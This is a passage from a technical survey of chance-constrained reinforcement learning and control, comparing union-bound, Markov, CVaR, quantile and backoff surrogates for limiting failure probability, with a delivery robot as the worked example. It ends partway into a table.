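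The union bound is also nearly tight if unsafe steps occur independently of each other. With a probability of 0.00001 at each of the 100 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], is 0.001, and the probability of at least one, p, is 0.0009995. But independence poorly describes a robot whose position at step 61 is nearly the same as at step 60.

### Splitting the limit over the steps

The surrogate limits only the sum of the 100 probabilities. A stricter version gives each step a fixed share of δ, which for the robot is 0.00001 per step. Suppose 95 steps of a route are on wide pavement with almost no risk, and five are on a narrow stretch beside the road. The fixed split allows those five steps a total of 0.00005 and leaves 95% of the limit unused. Under the summed form, each of the five could have a failure probability of 0.0002.

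Planning methods from control engineering often need separate limits because each limit gives a fixed safety distance when errors are normally distributed. If the robot's position error has a standard deviation of 10 cm, a limit of 0.00001 requires a planned distance of about 43 cm from the kerb, and a limit of 0.0002 requires about 35 cm. On a narrow pavement, the extra 8 cm could make the route unusable.

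*Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) describes the equal split as simple but generally conservative. The split there covers every obstacle as well as every time step, and many of the resulting constraints do not affect a given plan. Giving those constraints a share of zero improves on the equal split without further optimization. For power grids, *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) adds that an equal split is particularly wasteful when only a few constraints are ever violated, or when some are perfectly correlated.

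Risk allocation optimizes the shares along with the plan. Ono and Williams (2008), in *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, did this in two stages. The lower stage finds the best plan for given shares, and the upper stage adjusts the shares. In the robot's case, the upper stage would move unused allowance from the wide pavement to the narrow stretch. The upper stage is generally non-convex, so it is hard to solve exactly. Optimizing the plan and the shares in a single stage is no easier, because the two sets of variables multiply each other. Ono and Williams tested their method on depth planning for an underwater vehicle.

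Control engineers still use risk allocation. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) uses a two-stage search to choose the shares of risk that earlier work held constant, and *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) chooses the shares while the controller is running.

A learned policy does not need an explicit split of the risk across steps. If its 100 per-step risks sum to at most 0.001, they already form a valid split, so constraining only the sum permits exactly the same policies as the best possible split. With a single penalty λ on every unsafe step, training puts the risk where it increases return the most.

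Even the best split of the failure limit among the constraints does not remove the overcounting. Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2019), in *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises*, optimized the split for two masses joined by a spring and a damper, both of which had to stay below a boundary for 20 steps. They then simulated each plan 10,000 times. With a failure limit of 40%, the plan failed in only 4.2% of runs, and with a limit of 20% it failed in 2.2%. If the violation probabilities of the 40 constraints added up to the full limit, a failed run broke about nine constraints on average.

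Li and colleagues' own method transforms the correlated disturbances into independent components, whose probabilities can be multiplied instead of added. It failed in 22.6% and 8.9% of runs under the same limits, and its cost was 18% and 12% lower. On a second problem, aircraft pitch control, it took 4.9 seconds to compute a plan, compared with 1.8 seconds with the union bound. The failure limits are very loose. The plans were also fixed in advance, so they could not be adjusted after a disturbance to cut a violation short.

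### The Mars landing study

*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014; published in a journal in 2015) applies the summed form to dynamic programming. Its algorithm searches for the λ at which the expected number of unsafe steps meets the limit, and returns the policy from the safe end of the final search range instead of mixing two policies. Schmid and colleagues used this method in their comparisons.

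Their motivation was that space missions already state risk as a probability. Before the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere, ground operators checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity to decide whether to correct the course.

The simulated landing had three stages of steering. The first could move the expected landing point by up to 3,000 m, the second by 20 m and the third by 6 m. Their random errors had three-standard-deviation ranges of 500 m, 10 m and 2 m respectively. The map covered a real 2 km by 2 km Martian site at a resolution of one metre, giving four million states per stage. Steep slopes and rocks were the unsafe areas. The quantity to minimise was the distance the rover would have to drive after landing to visit a set number of the nine science targets.

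| Failure limit | Computed risk | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.81 m |
| 0.1% | 0.0160% | 644.82 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.54 m |

Making the limit a hundred times stricter added less than 8 m to the drive. At 0.1%, the policy used only a sixth of the allowed risk because of a jump in the solution, not because of the union bound. As λ passes about 800, the best aiming point moves from one science target to another with fewer obstacles around it, and no value of λ gives a risk in between. Mixing two policies closes this kind of gap, but the gap is small here because the computed solution is at most 0.67 m from the optimum. Over 40 random placements of the targets with a limit of 0.1%, the computation averaged about three minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

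The landing problem is a poor test of overcounting because a lander touches down only once. Ono and colleagues measured overcounting in a path-planning problem with 50 steps and five rectangular obstacles, using 10,000 simulated runs for each limit. With a limit of 10%, the expected number of unsafe steps was 0.087 and 8.05% of runs failed. With a limit of 1%, the expected number was 0.0095 and 0.81% of runs failed. Failed runs therefore averaged only about 1.1 unsafe steps at the 10% limit and 1.2 at the 1% limit. With a limit of 0.1%, only six runs failed (0.06%), too few for a useful comparison.

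Ono and colleagues conclude that the union bound is moderately conservative, which is true of their problem. Their vehicle could cross five grid cells in one step and incurred a penalty of λ for every step it spent inside an obstacle, so it could leave quickly, and doing so reduced its penalty. In Li and colleagues' example, the union bound overstated the risk about ninefold. A designer can find out which case applies by simulating the policy and counting the unsafe steps in the episodes that fail.

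### A bound on the return lost

A tenfold stricter limit on p does not necessarily mean a large loss of return. With normally distributed errors, reducing the probability of crossing the kerb at a given step from 0.001 to 0.0001 takes only about 20% more distance. Chen and colleagues bound the loss in general. Write R for the best return under the chance constraint and R′ for the best return under the surrogate, in an episode with steps 0 to T. Then:

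R′ ≤ R ≤ R′ + λ′ × δ × T/(T + 1)

Here λ′ is the surrogate's optimal multiplier, measured as return gained per unit increase in the permitted share of unsafe steps. The surrogate limits that share to δ/(T + 1), which is 0.00001 for the robot.

The lower bound on R holds because every policy that satisfies the surrogate satisfies the chance constraint. For the upper bound, Chen and colleagues relax the surrogate to allow an average share of unsafe steps of up to δ. Every policy with p ≤ δ meets this limit, because the average share is at most δ even if every step of its failed episodes is unsafe. The best return under the relaxed limit is therefore at least R. Relaxing the limit from δ/(T + 1) to δ raises it by δT/(T + 1), and the best return grows by at most λ′ per unit of increase.

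Suppose allowing the robot one more unsafe step per thousand deliveries would raise its average return by 0.002. That is a gain of 2 per unsafe step, or λ′ = 200 per unit of share. Using the surrogate then lowers the return by at most 200 × 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.2, which is small if the return is around 10. If the extra unsafe step raised the return by 0.02 instead, the loss could be as large as about 2, a fifth of the return.

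The bound assumes that the parameters θ can represent any policy. For a neural network, it holds with an additional error, which a large enough network can make as small as desired. The same assumption ensures that the expected-cost problem has no duality gap, which the proof also requires. The bound compares the best possible policies, so it does not cover the policies that training finds.

Chen and colleagues point out that the loss may not disappear as δ approaches zero, because λ′ also depends on δ and may grow. In simulated navigation with a flexible policy, the bound on the loss shrank as the required safety rose. In a harder navigation task with a policy of only 16 parameters, it showed no clear trend. In both tasks, training on the chance constraint gave a higher return than training on the surrogate at the same measured safety.

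They also trained a simulated lunar lander to stay below a speed limit throughout at least 95% of landings. Over ten training runs, policies trained on an expected cost did so in 89.0% of landings on average, compared with 93.3% or 95.3% for those trained on the chance constraint, depending on the gradient estimator. A policy that satisfied the conservative surrogate would have reached at least 95%, so either the expected-cost policies never met their constraint or its threshold was looser than the surrogate requires. The guarantee applies only to policies that meet the budget, and checking whether a policy meets a budget of 0.001 unsafe steps per episode takes many episodes.

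### Correcting for discounting

When Mestres and colleagues discount the count of unsafe steps, the robot's guarantee weakens from 0.001 to about 0.0017. The reason lies in the form of their constraint, which discounts both sides:

Σ γᵗ × P(Sₜ is unsafe) ≤ (δ/100) × Σ γᵗ, for t from 0 to 99

With γ = 0.99, the weights sum to 63.4, so the right-hand side is 0.000634. In the worst case, the policy's only unsafe steps come at the end of the delivery, where the weight is 0.37. Its expected number of unsafe steps can then reach 0.000634 / 0.37, or about 0.0017. If no failed delivery has more than one unsafe step, p equals this expected number.

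For steps 0 to T, the general factor is the average of 1/γᵗ:

κ = (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ) / (T + 1)

Dividing δ by κ restores the guarantee. For the robot, the constraint then uses 0.00058 instead of 0.001. Like the correction for the first-failure cost, this correction is stricter than necessary for policies whose unsafe steps come early.

Mestres and colleagues also give a simpler upper bound on the excess, δT(1 − γ)/(2γᵀ). It is considerably looser and would allow the robot's p to be as high as 2.3δ.

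The factor κ grows quickly with episode length. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would be about 30 for 500 steps, the length of the humanoid episodes in Mestres and colleagues' experiments, and about 2,300 for 1,000 steps. At 1,000 steps with δ = 0.001, the guarantee is only that p is below 2.3, which is true of any probability. For episodes this long, a useful guarantee requires a discount factor much closer to 1, or no discounting of the safety cost.

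### When failure means a large total cost

The union bound does not apply directly when failure means a total cost above a threshold d, as in Lu and Yi's definition. Markov's inequality does. If the total cost C is never negative, every episode with C ≥ d contributes at least d to the average, so

P(C ≥ d) ≤ E[C] / d

A budget of E[C] ≤ δ × d therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most δ. With d = 1 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, this is the union-bound surrogate again. Li and colleagues name Boole's inequality and Markov-type inequalities as the most popular ways to build conservative surrogates without sampling.

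The inequality is exact only if every episode's cost is either 0 or exactly d. Costs below the threshold count towards the budget although they are not failures, and so does any excess above it. Suppose that a delivery fails only if it has more than 10 unsafe steps. The surrogate then allows an average of 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 unsafe steps per delivery. The grazing and stranding policies both average 0.05, so the surrogate excludes them. Yet under this definition the grazing policy never fails, and the stranding policy fails in exactly 0.1% of deliveries, which meets the limit.

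### Safety margins tuned to measured failures

A different approach is to train the policy with a smaller safe region and measure how often it leaves the real one. Process engineers call the safety margin a backoff. For example, if g is how far the robot extends past the kerb, the real constraint is g ≤ 0, and a backoff of b = 20 cm tightens it to g + b ≤ 0. No inequality guarantees that a given b is large enough, so the guarantee has to come from testing.

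Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, automated the choice of margins:

1. Train a policy without backoffs, using a penalty for violations.
2. Simulate it many times. For each constraint and time step, set the initial backoff to the difference between a high quantile of g and its average.
3. Multiply the initial backoffs by a scale factor for each constraint, retrain the policy with the new margins and simulate it again.
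4. Compute a lower confidence bound on the share of safe episodes. Choose new scale factors and repeat until the bound is close to the target.

Each trial of step 3 requires retraining, so they chose the scale factors by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to select the next trial. It needed at most 13 iterations, each starting from the previous policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) used a simpler version with a single scale factor, found by bisection.

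The test problem was a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce a blue pigment. The policy controlled the light and nitrate inflow and had to keep both the nitrate concentration and the ratio of pigment to biomass below set levels.

| Model used for training | Required safe episodes | Without backoffs | With backoffs | Loss of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations, uncertain parameters | 99% | 51% | 100% | 2% |
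| Statistical model fitted to 8 episodes | 95% | 24% | 97% | 11% |

The low figures without backoffs are expected, because a policy that maximizes yield runs the process right up to the limit, where random disturbances push it over. The backoffs fixed this with a modest loss of yield. The measured share slightly exceeds the target by design, because the method aims to bring the lower confidence bound up to the target.

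At δ = 0.001 the same procedure would need much more simulation. The published tests used 1,000 runs, which, even without a failure, show only that the failure probability p is below 0.46% with 99% confidence. Showing that p is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 4,600 runs without a failure for each candidate policy. The stopping rule would also have to change, because it accepts a squared error of 0.0001. The bound on the share of safe episodes may therefore miss its target by as much as one percentage point, which is ten times the robot's limit.

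A designer can also use measured failures to correct a surrogate that is too strict. Instead of using the union bound, *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* adjusts a single safety parameter by bisection until the measured violation probability matches the desired one. For the robot, the designer could raise the budget on unsafe steps above 0.001 while measuring p. If failed deliveries continued to have ten unsafe steps on average, a budget of 0.01 would bring p to 0.001.

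Tuning removes the excess strictness, but the policy still optimizes a different objective because it is penalized for every unsafe step. In Schmid and colleagues' main vehicle test, where both methods were tuned to 90% safety, penalizing every unsafe step led to about 4% higher cost than penalizing each failed episode once. A designer who wants the robot to leave the road quickly after a failure may find that increase acceptable.

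## CVaR, quantiles and other tail measures as constraints

The union bound uses only whether the robot was in the road at each step. A simulator usually records more, such as the robot's distance from the kerb. Several surrogate constraints use this extra information through a severity score Z for each episode, which is positive exactly when the episode fails and measures how badly it fails.

For the delivery robot, let Z be the farthest that any part of it extends past the kerb during the delivery, in centimetres. If a wheel goes 10 cm into the road, Z = 10. If the robot's closest approach to the road is 30 cm, Z = −30. Because Z is the maximum over all 100 steps, P(Z > 0) is the failure probability p of the whole delivery, and no union bound is needed. When failure means a total cost C above a threshold d, the score is Z = C − d.

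### The failure limit as a quantile

The (1 − δ)-quantile of Z, written q, is the smallest number that Z stays at or below with probability at least 1 − δ. In finance it goes by the name value at risk, or VaR. With δ = 0.001, at most one delivery in a thousand has a score worse than q. Therefore

P(Z > 0) ≤ δ exactly when q ≤ 0

A chance constraint and a quantile constraint are the same requirement because P(Z ≤ z) never falls as z grows. This probability is at least 1 − δ for every z ≥ q and less than 1 − δ for every z < q, so P(Z ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ exactly when q ≤ 0. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses the two terms interchangeably.

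The quantile form is useful in training because q is a distance. Suppose two policies each complete 10,000 simulated deliveries without a failure, so both have an estimated p of zero. The estimate of q is the eleventh-largest score, which might be −2 cm for one policy and −20 cm for the other. The algorithm can use this difference to identify which policy is closer to the limit.

### CVaR and its formula

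Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes. Here that fraction is δ, so CVaR is the average Z of the worst 0.1% of deliveries. Those scores are all at least q, so their average is too. Requiring CVaR ≤ 0 therefore guarantees q ≤ 0, and with it p ≤ δ, which makes CVaR a conservative surrogate.

Suppose that, of the ten worst deliveries in 10,000, five go 10 cm into the road and five stay 2 cm clear of it. If these frequencies are exact, p is 0.0005, half the limit. But CVaR is (5 × 10 − 5 × 2) / 10 = 4 cm, so the policy fails the surrogate constraint. It would satisfy the constraint if the five safe deliveries stayed at least 10 cm clear of the road on average, because their clearance would then offset the depth of the failures within the worst 0.1%.

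This makes CVaR, unlike a limit on p, sensitive to the severity of a failure. Under CVaR, going deeper into the road after the first contact still counts against the policy.

To compute CVaR from its definition, an algorithm first has to find q. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that a single minimization gives both:

CVaR = minimum over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / δ }

The minimum occurs at ν = q. Raising ν lowers the expression when more than a fraction δ of episodes score above ν, and increases it when fewer do. In the example, ν = −2 gives −2 + (5 × 12 / 10,000) / 0.001 = 4, the value found above, while ν = 0 gives 5. If the expression is at most 0 for some ν, the policy meets the limit, even if that ν is not the exact quantile.

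Papers label the tail differently. For the worst 5% of outcomes, Chow and colleagues write 0.95, while *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) uses 0.05. All tail levels below are given as the tail fraction, 0.05 in this example.

### Why no convex bound of the same kind is tighter

Arkadi Nemirovski and Alexander Shapiro showed in 2006 that CVaR is the least conservative member of a large family of surrogates. The failure probability is the average of a step function that is 1 when Z > 0 and 0 otherwise. Replace the step with a function h that is convex, never negative, never decreasing, and at least 1 at zero. It lies on or above the step everywhere, even after rescaling Z by any positive number t, so

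p ≤ E[h(Z/t)]

and keeping the right-hand side at or below δ guarantees p ≤ δ.

A convex function lies on or above its tangent. If h has slope a at zero, then h(z) ≥ 1 + a × z, and since h is also never negative, h(z) ≥ max(0, 1 + a × z). (If a were zero, h would be at least 1 everywhere and the bound would be useless.) The slope a only changes the scale, which t already takes care of. So no h can give a smaller bound than the hinge function max(0, 1 + z) with the best choice of t. With the hinge, the requirement becomes

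E[max(0, 1 + Z/t)] ≤ δ

Multiplying both sides by t/δ and subtracting t gives −t + E[max(Z + t, 0)] / δ ≤ 0, which is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression with ν = −t.

Markov's inequality also belongs to this family. For a nonnegative total cost C and a threshold d, the ratio C/d equals the hinge with t fixed at d. The CVaR constraint lets t vary, so it is never stricter. Suppose a delivery fails if it has more than 10 unsafe steps, so that Z = C − 10. The grazing policy never fails, but it exceeded the budget from Markov's inequality. It has one unsafe step in each of its worst deliveries, so its CVaR is −9 and it satisfies the CVaR constraint. The stranding policy meets the limit, with 50 unsafe steps in exactly 0.1% of deliveries, but its CVaR is 40, so it violates the CVaR constraint.

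Convexity matters in control problems where Z is a convex function of the plan, because every local optimum of the whole problem is then also global. It does not help in this way when training a neural network policy, because that problem is not convex. The ranking of the bounds is still useful there, since it holds for any distribution of Z.

### How much stricter CVaR is than the limit

The answer depends on how quickly severe outcomes become rarer. Suppose the scores beyond q have an exponential tail with an average excess of σ:

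P(Z > z) = δ × exp(−(z − q)/σ) for z ≥ q

CVaR is then q + σ. Setting it to 0 gives q = −σ, and

p = δ × exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 × δ

The robot may fail in only 0.037% of deliveries instead of 0.1%. The quantile has to lie short of the kerb by the average excess σ, for example 5 cm. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves this result and extends it to heavier tails, in which extreme outcomes are more common. For a generalized Pareto tail, a standard model of such outcomes, with shape parameter ξ between 0 and 1, the factor 0.37 becomes (1 − ξ)^(1/ξ). At ξ = 0.5 it is 0.25, so the policy may fail only a quarter as often as its limit allows.

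A designer who is confident that the tail is exponential can remove the extra strictness by applying CVaR to the worst 0.27% of episodes, since 0.0027 / e is 0.001. If the tail is heavier, p still stays below 0.001, but p could exceed 0.001 if the tail falls off faster than exponentially near the kerb.

The choice of score also matters. If the score counts each centimetre in the road as only 0.1, the same deliveries fail, but the policy in the earlier example now has a CVaR of (5 × 1 − 5 × 2) / 10 = −0.5 and passes. Discounting the depth of failures brings the surrogate closer to the true limit, but it also weakens the penalty for deep excursions. The score is also no longer convex in distance, though a neural network policy would not have benefited from convexity anyway.

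### Pass/fail scores

Suppose the simulator records only whether a delivery failed, so Z is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If p is below δ, the worst fraction δ contains every failure and is filled up with safe deliveries that score 0. If p is δ or more, it contains nothing but failures. So

CVaR = min(1, p/δ)

Requiring CVaR ≤ 0 then forbids all failures. Raising the threshold to 0.5 gives p ≤ δ/2, and raising it to 0.99 gives p ≤ 0.99 × δ. These constraints are equivalent to limits on the first-failure cost and are no easier to learn.

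Counting unsafe steps is not enough either. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. If the failure probability p is at most δ, every unsafe step falls within the worst fraction δ of episodes, so the CVaR of N is E[N]/δ. Requiring this CVaR to be at most 1 gives E[N] ≤ δ, which is again the union-bound surrogate.

CVaR improves on these simpler constraints only when the score also distinguishes between safe episodes. Distance to the kerb does this, as does a total cost with a tolerated amount d well above zero. Many hazards have no obvious score of this kind. For example, a robot that delivers a parcel to the wrong person has failed, but it is hard to say how close a correct delivery came to being a wrong one.

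### Exponential bounds and smoothed indicators

Choosing h(z) = exp(z) in the Nemirovski–Shapiro family gives an exponential bound, also called a Bernstein or Chernoff bound:

p ≤ E[exp(Z/t)] for every t > 0

Its advantage is that if Z is a sum of independent terms, the expectation splits into a product with one factor per term. An engineer who knows the distribution of each disturbance can then compute the bound without simulation. It is stricter than CVaR, as the hinge argument requires. Suppose that the robot's score Z is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The average clearance it needs is then:

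| Constraint at δ = 0.001 | Average clearance | Resulting p |
|---|---|---|
| Exact limit | 30.9 cm | 0.001 |
| CVaR | 33.7 cm | 0.00038 |
| Exponential bound | 37.2 cm | 0.0001 |

Chow and colleagues trace the use of exponential criteria in sequential decision problems to 1972 and note that the parameter that sets the degree of caution is often hard to choose. These criteria are also hard to estimate from samples. For example, in the last row of the table, half of the expectation comes from failed deliveries, but 10,000 simulated deliveries contain only one failure on average.

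A smoothed indicator replaces the step with a curve that rises gradually from 0, such as

2 / (1 + exp(−Z/τ))

where τ sets the width of the rise. The factor of 2 keeps the curve on or above the step, so that holding its average at or below δ guarantees p ≤ δ. Without that factor, the curve gives a failure with Z just above 0 a value of about one half, and the constraint is not conservative. The curve is not convex, so the hinge argument does not apply to it. As τ shrinks, every failure comes to count as 2 and every safe episode as 0, so the average approaches 2p and the constraint allows a failure probability of only about δ/2.

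A wider curve causes a greater difficulty at a strict limit, because safe episodes also add to the average. Suppose a robot always keeps 20 cm from the kerb and never fails. With τ = 3 cm the average is 0.0025, so the constraint rejects this safe policy. With τ = 2 cm the average is 0.00009 and the policy passes. But with a narrower curve, fewer episodes fall on the sloping part, and the algorithm can learn only from those episodes whether a small change in clearance helps.

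### The CVaR policy gradient

To train a policy under a CVaR constraint, the algorithm needs to know how CVaR changes with the parameters θ. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives a short route. At the minimizing ν, a small change in ν has no first-order effect, so the algorithm can hold ν at q and differentiate only the expectation:

gradient of CVaR = E[ max(Z − q, 0) × ∇ log P(actions taken) ] / δ

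The factor ∇ log P is the gradient, with respect to θ, of the log-probability of the episode's actions under the policy. Moving θ in the direction opposite to the whole expression makes actions from severe episodes less likely. The formula does not involve the environment's transition probabilities, so simulated episodes are enough to estimate it.

Tamar and colleagues derived this gradient for policies that influence the distribution of outcomes, which earlier CVaR methods could not handle. Their estimator sorts a batch of episodes by score, uses the score at the edge of the tail as the estimate of q, and averages over the episodes beyond it. Applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst episodes without subtracting q ignores how the edge of the tail moves when θ changes, and they give an example in which the resulting error is arbitrarily large. Even with the subtraction, the estimate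 is biased because q comes from the same batch, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N for N episodes.

Their theory assumes a score that varies continuously. For discrete scores, they suggest adding a tiny amount of random noise, though they had no trouble without it in their experiments with a discrete score. Noise would not help with a pass/fail score, because it would only rank the safe episodes at random.

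Chow and colleagues built the gradient into a constrained algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of episodes it makes three updates:

1. Raise ν if more than the chosen fraction of episodes have scores above it, and lower it otherwise.
2. Change θ to reduce expected cost + λ × CVaR.
3. Adjust λ by comparing the estimated CVaR with its limit.

The step sizes shrink at different rates, so that ν settles fastest and λ slowest. Under these conditions, the algorithm provably converges to a locally optimal policy. The best policy may depend on the constraint cost accumulated so far, so this cost is added to the state. For the robot, the equivalent is its deepest excursion so far.

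In their first experiment, a buyer had to purchase goods within 20 time steps while the price doubled or halved at each step. One version of each algorithm limited CVaR, the average cost of the worst 5% of runs, to 3, and a second version put the same limit on the quantile.

| Algorithm | Average cost | Quantile | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 1.18 | 4.01 | 4.46 |
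| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Policy gradient, quantile limit | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Actor–critic, CVaR limit | 1.34 | 1.29 | 2.21 |
| Actor–critic, quantile limit | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |

An actor–critic method learns an estimate of future cost alongside the policy. In the last row, the policy kept the quantile at 2.30 but averaged 4.01 in its worst 5% of runs, which shows that a quantile limit is a poor guide to severity. In theory, the quantile limit is looser than the CVaR limit, so the best policy under it should have an average cost that is no higher. But the actor–critic policy trained under the quantile limit had an average cost of 1.82, against 1.34 for the one trained under CVaR. All four constrained policies stayed well inside their limits. Chow and colleagues attribute the slack in the CVaR runs to local optima. In these runs, which policy training found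 mattered more than how conservative the surrogate was.

### How few episodes the gradient uses

Only episodes in the tail enter the CVaR gradient. At δ = 0.001, a batch of 10,000 deliveries has ten such episodes, but only nine have nonzero weight in Tamar and colleagues' estimator, because the tenth marks the edge of the tail. The other 9,990 deliveries only help locate q. If the tail is exponential, an average over ten excesses has a standard error of about 32% of the mean, before counting randomness in the actions.

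CVaR still works better than counting failures when p is small. A policy with p = 0.0001 fails on average once in a batch of 10,000 deliveries, and more than a third of such batches contain no failures. The CVaR gradient always uses the ten worst deliveries in the batch, most of which are near misses.

Published experiments had an easier task. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 simulated runs, so the worst 5% contained 25,000. Tamar and colleagues trained a policy to play Tetris, maximizing the average score of the worst 50 games in each batch of 1,000. The policy's average score over all games fell somewhat, but it did better in its worst games, mainly by avoiding deep gaps, which score well when filled but bring the stack closer to the top. When they moved to the worst 1% with batches of 200, only two games fell in the tail, and one of those set the cutoff. Importance sampling, which draws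 bad episodes more often and reweights them to correct for it, then made learning more than twice as fast. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) also uses importance sampling because too few episodes fall in the tail.

### Training on the quantile itself

A quantile constraint avoids CVaR's conservatism, but its gradient is awkward:

gradient of q = (gradient of P(Z > z) at z = q) / (density of Z at q)

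The density measures how common episodes with scores close to q are, and it is hard to estimate from samples. Li, Ruan and Geng (2025) leave it out in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Since the density is always positive, dropping it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, and the penalty weight λ can compensate for the change in length. In effect, their algorithm gives the same penalty to every sample worse than the current quantile. (The formulas in the paper reverse this inequality.) The algorithm also smooths the estimate of q over successive batches.

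They also address an imbalance in how fast λ rises and falls. Early in training, q may be several times the permitted cost d, so λ rises rapidly. Once the policy is safe, λ falls slowly, because q cannot go below zero and q − d is therefore never less than −d. The policy stays overcautious while λ comes down. Their "tilted" update makes increases slow and decreases fast when most of the recent quantile estimates have been above d, and does the reverse when most have been below it. At the start of training, λ can fall roughly ten times as fast as it rises.

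The experiments used three navigation tasks with 1,000-step episodes. An episode fails if its collision cost exceeds 15. The baseline was QCPO, a 2022 method that approximates the quantile by the expected cost plus a correction based on an assumed distribution.

| Task | Required safe episodes | QCPO: safe episodes, return | Tilted quantile: safe episodes, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles | 90% | 92%, 8.6 | 89%, 16.1 |
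| Fixed obstacles | 95% | 97%, 2.1 | 95%, 14.2 |
| Random goals | 90% | 91%, 10.0 | 90%, 14.4 |
| Random goals | 95% | 97%, 3.5 | 94%, 12.5 |
| Moving obstacles | 90% | 92%, 0.33 | 90%, 0.77 |
| Moving obstacles | 95% | 94%, −1.43 | 93%, −0.66 |

A method that limited the expected cost to 15 met that limit, but fewer than 70% of its episodes were safe. The gains in return over QCPO are large and come partly from the tilted update. Without that update, the return at the 95% level fell from 14.2 to 10.3 with fixed obstacles and from 12.5 to 5.3 with random goals.

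In three of the six cases, the share of safe episodes was one or two percentage points too low, although Li, Ruan and Geng describe their constraints as fully met. Errors of that size matter little when the limit is 10%, but they are too large when it is 0.1%. Their proof of convergence to the optimum also assumes that the objective is strictly concave in θ, which does not hold for a neural network.

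### A spacecraft trained on an empirical quantile

In *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues, 2026), each training episode simulates 512 copies of a spacecraft with different random starting errors. The policy receives only the average and spread of the group, and at each step it chooses one correction to a precomputed flight plan and one feedback rule for all the copies. The algorithm then sorts the 512 scores, takes the 487th as the 95% quantile and subtracts a penalty from the reward if that value is above zero. A standard reinforcement learning method can maximize this reward without computing the gradient of the quantile.

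The main test was a flight from Earth to Mars with a series of engine impulses. Each impulse had to stay below 0.76 km/s with 95% probability, and the spacecraft had to arrive within Mars's sphere of influence, which has a radius of about 577,000 km, with 95% probability. A third requirement limited the spread of arrival positions and velocities. Training took about ten hours on a workstation.

In 100,000 test flights, the learned policy's 95% quantile of fuel use, expressed as total velocity change, was 12.66 km/s. This was 5.5% less than the 13.40 km/s that an established trajectory optimizer needed. All the test flights reached Mars's sphere of influence, and the worst arrived 397,000 km from the planet. The result held when the starting errors followed a uniform distribution instead of a normal one, with fuel use of 13.08 km/s.

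Zero misses in 100,000 flights implies a failure probability far below 5%, and even below 0.1%. The low failure rate is due to the restriction on spread, which was stricter than the quantile constraint. When Chaudhary and colleagues increased the random disturbances during flight, the spread requirement failed at about 30 times the nominal level, while the share of flights reaching Mars fell to 94.9% only at about 49 times.

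The limit on impulses also applies to each impulse separately, so the chance that at least one impulse in a flight exceeds the cap may be well above 5%. In the second test, a 20-second rocket landing, the policy used less than 1% more propellant than a plan that ignored uncertainty. The requirement to stay within a cone above the landing site applied only to the average path, so it did not limit how often individual rockets left the cone.

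At δ = 0.001, a group of 512 copies is too small. The 99.9% quantile of 512 scores is the largest score, so the penalty depends on a single copy. A policy exactly at the limit would receive no penalty in 60% of training episodes, and one that fails five times as often would receive none in 8%. Each training episode would need about 25,000 copies to have as many beyond the quantile as in the published experiment.

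### Learned cost distributions

An algorithm can also learn the whole distribution of future costs and compute the tail measure from it. Keswani and colleagues train a neural network that takes a state, an action and a level between 0 and 1, and returns the corresponding quantile of the remaining cost. Averaging its outputs over levels in the tail estimates CVaR. The network is trained on every step, by comparing its prediction with the cost of that step plus its own prediction for the next state, so it uses far more data than the ten worst deliveries in a batch.

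The weakness is accuracy in the far tail. If the network's root-mean-square error over all quantile levels is η, Keswani and colleagues show that the error in CVaR for the worst fraction ε is at most

η / √ε

The bound is 1.4 × η for the worst 50% and 32 × η for the worst 0.1%. The error reaches it only if all of the error lies in the tail, but we should expect most of it there. If each training update draws 32 quantile levels at random, a level above 0.999 comes up about once in 31 updates. If the training data contains no example of a robot swerving into the road, the network can't learn from that data how bad such an event is.

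This kind of error can also go undetected when an algorithm sets λ from the network's own estimate. If the network underestimates the tail, the penalty stays low and the policy keeps failing. Keswani and colleagues therefore adjust λ using the measured CVaR of recent episodes, although the network still determines which actions count as risky.

On ten Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, their method had the lowest average cost in seven. When a two-legged walker had to run below a speed limit, the method's average cost was 5.1, compared with 13.9 for the next best. But these experiments constrained the average cost of the worst 50% of outcomes, and the results are averages over 30 evaluation episodes per training run, so they don't show what share of episodes exceeded the limit. Even if costs have an exponential tail, a CVaR constraint on the worst 50% allows 18% of episodes to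 exceed the limit. In a driving simulator with a stricter limit of 0.1 collisions or road departures per episode, none of the methods they tried met the limit.

### Tail fractions in use

| Work | Outcome in the tail | Tail fraction | Multiple of δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
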